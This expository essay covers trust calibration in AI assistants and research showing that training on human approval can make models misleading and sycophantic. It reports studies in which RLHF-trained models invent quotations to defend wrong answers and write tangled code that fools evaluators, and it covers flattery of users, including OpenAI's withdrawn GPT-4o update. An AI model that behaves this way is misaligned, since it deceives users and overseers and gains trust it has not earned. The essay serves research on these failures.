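A developer who wants people to trust an assistant for good reason needs a way to check whether they do. Researchers use the word "calibration" for two kinds of match. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's trustworthiness. Even if the shop owner's assistant put the right confidence percentage next to every entry, she could still trust it too much because she never looks at the percentages.

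### Confidence calibration

If the assistant attaches a percentage to each entry, nine in ten of the entries it marks 90% should be right, and six in ten of those it marks 60%. In the notation of Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, a model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(x) = α) = α, for every α from 0 to 1

Here f(x) is the assistant's percentage for entry x, and Y is 1 if the entry is right and 0 if it is wrong.

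No real assistant meets this exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the entries into groups with similar percentages and compares each group's average confidence with the share that turned out right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of entries in group b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (p − y)² over all the entries, where p is the confidence in an entry and y is 1 or 0 as before. Lower is better on both measures.

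Suppose the assistant makes 100 entries and gets 80 right. It marks 50 entries with 90% confidence, and all 50 are right. It marks the other 50 with 50% confidence, and 30 are right. In each group, confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared error, which is 0.1² = 0.01 for each entry marked 90% and 0.5² = 0.25 for each entry marked 50%, so it comes to 0.13.

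Another assistant also gets 80 right but gives every entry 80% confidence. Its ECE is a perfect 0, although the owner can't use its percentages to decide which entries to check. The Brier score does penalise this, giving the assistant 0.16.

Vashistha and Farahi go further and argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness. They simulated 400 data sets of 15,000 cases each. One model was well calibrated, but they had built it to be bad at telling cases apart. Another gave the wrong probabilities but ranked the cases correctly. When each model used its best cut-off, the miscalibrated one led to better decisions.

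That seems right about what a model can achieve, but someone still has to find the cut-off for checking entries. Suppose it costs the owner $2 to check an entry and $50 to miss an error. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2/50, or 4%. If the assistant's percentages are calibrated, she can work out on the first day that she should check every entry it marks below 96%. If it ranks entries perfectly but halves every percentage, the right cut-off is 48%, and she would need a record of past errors to discover that.

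Chatbots usually don't state their confidence as a percentage, and the simplest sign of low confidence is an admission of ignorance. The AA-Omniscience test, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guessed instead of admitting ignorance, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

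Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, which makes it easy to mistake for the chance that an answer is wrong. In an invented example, one model can correctly answer 95 questions in 100 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. It gives about 98 answers, of which 3 are wrong. A second model can correctly answer only 50 and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so it gives 52 answers, of which 2 are wrong. The second model's answers are wrong slightly more often (4% against 3%), even though its hallucination rate is far lower. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so a user also needs to know how often it lacks the answer.

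Well-calibrated confidence may do little to make people's trust appropriate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that measuring calibration is often not enough to reveal the risk of over-reliance, because people also respond to things like explanations and a human-like manner. Some research blurs the difference between calibration and appropriate trust. *I Don't Know* aims at appropriate trust, but tests its certainty-reporting system on 90 pairs of questions and background texts, without any users. The system also calculates certainty from how close the question, text and answer are in meaning, so a wrong answer that stays close to a relevant text could score well.

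### Why a match on average is not enough

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people's use of automated machines, gives the standard account of trust calibration. It describes failures from both too much trust and too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

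Lee and See call trust calibrated when it corresponds to the system's capabilities. If τ is the owner's trust and k is the assistant's trustworthiness, as before, this means τ = k. The owner over-trusts the assistant if τ > k and under-trusts it if τ < k. One way to put the two on the same scale is to measure τ by how often she accepts the assistant's entries and k by how often those entries are right.

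Suppose again that the assistant gets 80 of 100 entries right and she accepts 80. If she accepts exactly the correct ones, she accepts no errors. If she picks 80 at random, on average she accepts 16 of the 20 errors and redoes 16 correct entries. The gap between τ and k is zero in both cases.

The table also includes costs. Redoing an entry takes $2 worth of her time, and an uncaught error costs her $5. She makes no errors herself, so doing all the books without the assistant would cost $200.

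| What the owner does | Entries right | Entries accepted | Errors that pass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts exactly the correct entries | 80 | 80 | 0 | $40 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 80 | 80 | 16 | $120 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 100 | 20 | $100 |
| Buys a worse assistant and accepts 30 at random | 30 | 30 | 21 | $245 |

If she accepts everything, she over-trusts the assistant by 20 points, but she is better off than if she accepts 80 entries at random, which leaves no gap. With the worse assistant, the gap is again zero, but she would be better off not using that assistant. She could do better by accepting exactly the 30 correct entries, but she would probably have to check all 100 to find them.

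A zero gap is therefore a poor target by itself. The owner's trust also has to differ between good and bad entries. Two of Lee and See's terms partly describe this requirement. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far it attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose the assistant gets 78 of 80 domestic sales right but only 2 of 20 foreign ones. If the owner trusts it at 80% for everything, her trust is exactly right on average, but somewhat too low for domestic sales and far too high for foreign ones.

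The target would also have to require that the assistant be good enough to be worth using, and weight mistakes by how serious they are, since a misspelt supplier's name matters less than an unlawful deduction. Even then, it would leave out the causal part of warranted trust, because an owner could accept the right entries for a bad reason.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire dates from 2000 and concerns automation in general, with seven items about trust and five about distrust. Researchers often replace "the system" with "the artificial intelligence" in its items and rarely test whether the altered version still works.

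Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. In the original version, all 12 items are meant to measure one thing, from distrust at the bottom of the scale to trust at the top. The answers did not fit that structure, but they fitted better when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate scales, as an earlier validation study had also found for automation. Part of the split may come from the wording, since all the trust items are positive and all the distrust items are negative, and people tend to answer the two kinds differently.

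Even so, a single average can make someone with strong, conflicting views look almost neutral. Suppose the owner scores 6 out of 7 on trust, because the assistant's sums are always right, and 6 on distrust, because she suspects it of favouring a lender. If a researcher reverses her distrust answers and averages all 12 items, her score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or about 4.3. Someone who has no opinion and answers 4 to everything scores 4.0.

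A more basic problem with questionnaires is that they can't show whether someone's trust is at the right level. If the owner's trust is 5.5 out of 7 and the assistant is right 80% of the time, a researcher can't tell whether she trusts it too much. The researcher can see whether her score rises and falls with the assistant's accuracy, but other things, such as flattery, may move it as well.

Behaviour is easier to compare with accuracy. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people estimated the number of beans in a jar, saw a language model's advice and could then revise their estimate. The usual measure for such tasks is the weight of advice:

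(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 300, sees advice of 500 and settles on 450 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice that people followed. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, as the owner does when she accepts 80 entries at random. A higher ratio is better, but it can favor people who get almost nothing from the system. Someone who follows 2% of good advice and 1% of bad advice scores 2, while someone who follows 90% and 50% scores 1.8.

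People's behavior is also an imperfect guide to their trust. Lee and See point out that things like workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. The owner may accept every entry in the week before the tax deadline because she has no time to check them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which information about a system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The review also found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, which makes results hard to compare.

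Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk. They therefore argue that asking people whether they trust a model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness if those people could easily do the task themselves or would lose nothing from a mistake. When they applied this standard to seven language tasks that researchers commonly use, only two or three passed. Most experiments would have trouble meeting it. People in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, for example, could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents for good answers, whereas the shop owner could face a tax penalty.

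### Changing the system to see whether trust moves

A single measurement of trust cannot show what the trust depends on. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose a test based on their causal definition:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for instance by damaging it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle.
3. Measure their trust again.

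The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A developer could test the shop owner's trust this way by breaking the foreign-sales rule in her copy of the assistant while keeping its tone and layout the same. It would be better to use old invoices than her real tax return. If her trust in the assistant's foreign-sales entries stayed the same, that trust never depended on how well the assistant handled them.

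The test would need a second group of owners whose assistant did not change, because trust drifts as people get used to a product. The result also depends on how long people have to notice the change. A penalty can take two years to arrive, so an hour-long experiment would make nearly all trust in the assistant's deductions look unwarranted.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Should I Trust This?*, but different people saw the good and the bad versions. Each of 5,151 American adults who regularly used generative AI looked at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a house plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as a physics answer that multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Everyone then rated their trust in the chatbot's responses, learned whether the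 answer was right, and rated their trust again.

Before people learned whether the chatbot's answer was correct, those who had seen a correct answer trusted the chatbot only 0.084 standard deviations more than those who had seen an incorrect one. Afterwards, the difference was 1.935 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the correct answer would be more trusting about 52% of the time before learning this and about 91% of the time after. By the test of Jacovi and colleagues, hardly any of the initial trust was warranted. However, these people saw one static screenshot and had nothing at stake, so they had little reason to think hard about it.

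Repeated feedback helps people adjust their reliance to how reliable an advisor is. Jones and colleagues varied advisors' reliability and told people the right answer after each question. People came to rely more on the better language models, but did not adjust to human advisors in the same way. Jones and colleagues call this calibration, but it shows that reliance moved in the right direction more than that it reached the right level. In one experiment, 83% of people relied on the model from the first question. When a model was consistently unhelpful, people's reliance fell to about chance only if they had already been very confident in their own answer.

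### Warnings, explanations and displays of uncertainty

Because such feedback often comes late or never, researchers have looked for useful information to show alongside an AI's answer. Changing how often people follow an AI has proved easier than getting them to follow it when they should.

Warren and colleagues tested several kinds of confidence label, putting high-confidence and low-confidence versions on both right and wrong answers. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 out of 5, and of those with a low-confidence label at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The label affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right, so a badly calibrated label could easily mislead people.

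Even a well-calibrated confidence percentage could mislead users. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she would presumably check less herself, even if the percentage was exactly right.

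A simple reminder to verify the advice did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which analysed the answers of 397 people. On difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test, the reminder reduced the share of bad advice that people followed from 56% to 44%. They followed slightly more of the good advice, 71% instead of 66%. The ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62. Highlighting uncertain words also made people follow less bad advice (38%), but they seemed to follow less good advice too (52%). On the questions about jars of beans, neither reminders nor any other intervention tested reliably improved the ratio.

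The researchers suspect that people would learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested other ways of communicating risk to people looking for health information, but participants saw the warnings only once, so the study does not show whether they would come to ignore them. It measured participants' trust and how sure they felt about when to use AI, but not whether they relied on it at the right times.

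*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared the effect of explanations to the effect of links to sources. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. The last two columns of the table combine the results into the share of questions people would get right, first with an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and then with one that is right 95% of the time.

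| What came with the AI's answer | People followed it when it was right | People followed it when it was wrong | People's accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | People's accuracy, AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 75% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 77% |

People followed wrong answers so often because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, although they clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in how often people followed wrong answers.

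The advantage of sources here depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If people followed a better AI at the same rates, explanations alone would beat sources alone once it was right more than about 75% of the time, because people would lose more by rejecting good answers than by accepting bad ones. Many experiments use systems this unreliable to get enough errors to study, which may make scepticism look more useful than it is with current models. But the calculation counts every error equally, and an owner who faces a large penalty for one bad deduction might still prefer the sources.

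More detailed displays of uncertainty have had disappointing results so far. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, with answers from a language model that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

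The shading raised people's agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the model was right. The diagram led people to check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without it, and made fewer web searches. Accuracy was similar in all four groups, between 62% and 66%. The model, GPT-4o mini, is well behind current ones, and the researchers suggest that its uncertainty figures were often overconfident. Better figures might help, but people who stop checking rely on the figures as well as the answer.

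### Where the measure of trustworthiness comes from

In all of these experiments, the researchers already know the correct answer, such as the number of beans in the jar or the right dose, so they can tell when someone trusted the AI too much. The shop owner's tax return has something close to a correct answer, but there is none for her assistant's emails to suppliers.

In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) specify a task and rate how well people know a system's trustworthiness for it before asking how much users should trust the system. The ratings run from level 1 to level 4 and cover performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A system that performs badly can still get a high performance rating if people know how well it performs. At level 1, its performance is unknown, so users have nothing to match their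 trust to.

Calibration research therefore assumes an answer to the philosophical question of what makes a system trustworthy, usually that it is accurate. Vashistha and Farahi use a more demanding standard, under which a model is trustworthy for a class of decisions if no other model could achieve a better result. They cite Baier among the philosophers behind their theory, but their formula leaves out the goodwill that she thought trust depends on. The formula also doesn't specify whose results count. If results are measured by the software company's profits, an assistant that steers the owner towards a lender who pays commission could qualify as perfectly trustworthy.

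The choice of what counts as trustworthy can reverse a finding. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of the books right and steers the owner to that lender, and her trust in it is 0.95. A researcher who measures accuracy will call her trust calibrated. One who thinks a trustworthy assistant must keep an implied commitment to impartial advice will say she trusts it far too much. Further measurement of the owner can't settle their disagreement, because it is about which standard her trust should be compared with.

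Once someone has chosen a standard of trustworthiness, the research can still show how closely people's trust follows it. The results so far are discouraging even for an easy standard like correctness. If people trust wrong answers to a short physics problem almost as much as right ones, their trust probably follows goodwill or commitment no better, because those are harder to see.

For work without an answer key, such as the emails to suppliers, a researcher could ask a panel of experts to rate the assistant and use their ratings as the measure of trustworthiness. Calibration would then mean agreement between the owner's trust and the panel's approval. An assistant could raise its ratings by writing better emails, or by writing emails that experts like more but are no better.

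## What training on human approval does to trust

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards an assistant for doing better work, but also for doing work that people merely like more. A rater's approval reflects how trustworthy an answer seems, so this training can make an assistant seem more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that a "good score" might mean:

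- **True correctness (R\*)** is what the developer wants. For a tax return, it is the verdict of experts with as much time as they need.
- **Human ratings (R_human)** are the verdicts of ordinary evaluators, who have a few minutes and may miss subtle errors or warm to a confident tone.
- **The training reward (R_train)** is an automatic imitation of those ratings, because paying people to judge every trial answer would cost too much. Training directly raises only this one.

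The training reward has the raters' weaknesses and some of its own. The shared weaknesses are more dangerous because a person who checks an answer that exploits them will probably approve it, whereas they will reject the nonsense that comes from exploiting the others.

A little arithmetic shows what the model gains from each. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

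approval = c × h + (1 − c) × f

Suppose an assistant gets 60 answers in 100 right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 48% + 16% = 64%. The assistant could raise this to 74% either by correcting 25 of its 40 wrong answers or by arguing for all 40 more persuasively, so that raters approve 65% of them instead of 40%.

Correcting one answer raises its chance of approval by h − f, which is 40 percentage points here. If raters approved only 5% of wrong answers, the gain would be 75 points. If they could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all, h would equal f, and correcting an answer would not raise its chance of approval.

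### Readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would make a model more convincing without making it more correct. In most earlier experiments on misleading AI, researchers had instructed models to mislead people or deliberately rewarded them for doing so.

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens and answers a question about it. They cut the choices to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model argue for its choice. In APPS, a model writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, about 34 on average. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

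For QuALITY, the researchers tried two training rewards. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The other was general and came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and vote. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

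The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which answers came from a model trained with RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
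|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They were still trying, since the programmers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

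After RLHF, the reading model was better at inventing evidence. Before, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and backed it with plausible quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators could not follow, so they had to rely on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of those in the dataset. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

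In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the added approval was unwarranted, because the models' ability to give correct answers had hardly changed. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect such errors by examining the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The method they used had been nearly perfect at detecting flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

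### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment. When they ran the original code for QuALITY, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

They traced the problem to the training setup. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, which removed the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to reward the right answer, so h and f in the formula above were nearly equal.

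Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave the full story to both models and repeated the training with the general reward. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

This reverses the finding about correctness in one of the three settings. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the retrained model's remaining errors would fool more people or fewer. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, which had produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% and whose reward model also lacked the story. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest the token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code,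 but did not retrain a model to test this.

Switching models also seems to have mattered. When the researchers kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. They do not count this as reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy. That definition is too narrow for a question about trust, because a bookkeeping assistant that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same will still receive trust it has not earned.

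Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, which uses paid annotators. They think the reported effects are probably much too large.

The first author of the original paper told them that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full story either. They replied that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. Withholding a text from the reward model is plainly a mistake when a company is training a model to answer questions about that text. But a rater who compares two answers about the shop owner's taxes may never see her invoices, and correcting the code will not change that. The original experiment may represent such cases reasonably well,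 even though it represents reading comprehension poorly.

### People who want to be right

The evaluators in that experiment wanted the correct answer and earned more for finding it. Someone who asks an AI about a quarrel with a friend may want to hear that the friend was to blame. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can win this person's approval even if the error would be easy to find.

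Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

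They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. One of these experiments also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

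After these live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable version gave 25% higher ratings of how right they were and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being right were 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair was 21% to 28% lower.

People also preferred the version that had this effect on them. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues had already reported these figures, from two of the three experiments. In the published version, the quality advantage ranges from 9% to 15%.

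The critical version had to treat people's behaviour as unjustified whether or not it was, and in 800 real conflicts that must sometimes have been unfair. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect annoyance at unfair criticism more than a taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

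Naveed and Fain (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When users in a benchmark kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

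Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on their emails. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one.

Disagreement lowered trust in the AI somewhat, but extra flattery did not detectably raise it. The ordinary version already sided with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so there may have been little room to make it more agreeable. Each study had about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could also have missed gains as small as the 6% to 9% that Cheng and colleagues found.

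*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies from 2026 with 3,075 people, one of which followed participants over time and included a neutral AI. The researchers found that the harm from sycophancy can spread to people's dealings with one another. These studies support the broader concern about sycophancy, but they do not repeat the comparison behind Cheng and colleagues' trust ratings.

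### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This corresponds to lowering α, the weight on real quality, in the earlier formula r = αq + (1 − α)s.

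OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish figures on how much each change contributed. Changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release failed partly because they also relied on approval. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

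User approval had therefore served both as part of the training reward and as evidence that the training had worked. The test was unlikely to reveal a weakness it shared with the reward. Seeing the problem took no special expertise, since testers had sensed something before the release and the company recognised it within days. A single pleasant answer may deserve a thumbs-up, but that rating doesn't show whether a model should give everybody pleasant answers.

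OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. Both changes address the failure directly. OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. This could help if people come to resent flattery, but Cheng and colleagues found that people wanted to go back to the flattering version.

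### How much of it comes from approval

Research from 2026 suggests that training on what people like only partly explains sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements of the kind developers use for training. The researchers scored how much each answer agreed with the user and noted whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user equally in most pairs from two of the collections, and in the largest share of pairs from the third.

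When two answers differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters tended to prefer the more agreeable one, though often because the user was right. In HH-RLHF, which used paid crowdworkers, raters chose the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries.

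The collections differed most on mistaken moral claims. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role may matter. Chatbot Arena voters choose between answers to their own questions, so an agreeable answer flatters the voter.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect once training optimises for it, a process that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses formally. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits this effect. If agreeing answers earn Δ more reward than honest ones, the ideal result of this training is

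new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(Δ / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, Δ is the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. If the model agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training, it will do so 23% of the time after training with β = 1. With β = 0.1, which lets it drift much further, it will do so 65% of the time.

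Real models do not seem to have changed nearly as much at this stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Each model first went through general training on text, then learned to imitate example answers (instruction tuning), and was then trained on people's preferences. The table shows sycophancy rates averaged over the three models.

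| Type of sycophancy | After general training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the rise in the last two rows came from instruction tuning. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but reduced it in four others and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

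These results weaken the case against preference training, but they do not rule out approval as a cause of flattery. Instruction tuning can use example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says its own training does, and those models may have learned to please people. The three open models also learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the separate reward model of standard RLHF or live feedback like ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. A company that optimises harder for approval, or collects it from the people being flattered, could get a different result.

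*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that RLHF did not improve results on most of the trustworthiness benchmarks it used. At the time, this was a useful correction to the assumption that a model people preferred would also be more trustworthy in other ways. The comparison by Yang and colleagues adds detail on sycophancy, showing that preference training can reduce it in one model and increase it in another.

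### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

A developer can score different qualities of a response separately instead of combining them into one score. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) divided the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, using the evidence provided, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. Training on these reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 17 points on a test with a form of pressure absent from training.

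A model can also learn to resist correction too much. If the shop owner corrects her assistant about the date of an invoice, it should change its answer. An assistant trained never to give way might keep defending the wrong date, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this kind of problem. A test that only counts how often a model changes its answer would score this failure as an improvement, so developers also need to test whether the model changes a wrong answer when given a good reason.

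Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not automatically solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with judging instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the instructions emphasised them. The effect was modest, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

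Changing how an assistant is trained may not be enough if the finished assistant knows a lot about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The bookkeeping assistant could therefore become more agreeable after a year with the shop owner, even if the company never retrained it. Yang and colleagues would rather address sycophancy early, by choosing better material for general training and instruction tuning, than try to remove it at the end.

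Telling users about the problem is easier than fixing it, but has limited effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust, but it did not reliably make them less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. A developer who measured only trust would therefore overestimate how well the warning worked.

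It is hard to say how much the companies have improved since April 2025. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini was 60% accurate under pressure, so at least one later model still gave way often. But Naveed and Fain did not test the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, so their result does not measure progress. An instruction to put accuracy first raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy to 82%, which shows that some improvement is possible without retraining, although a company's customers may like the improved version less.

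### Whether better checking is enough

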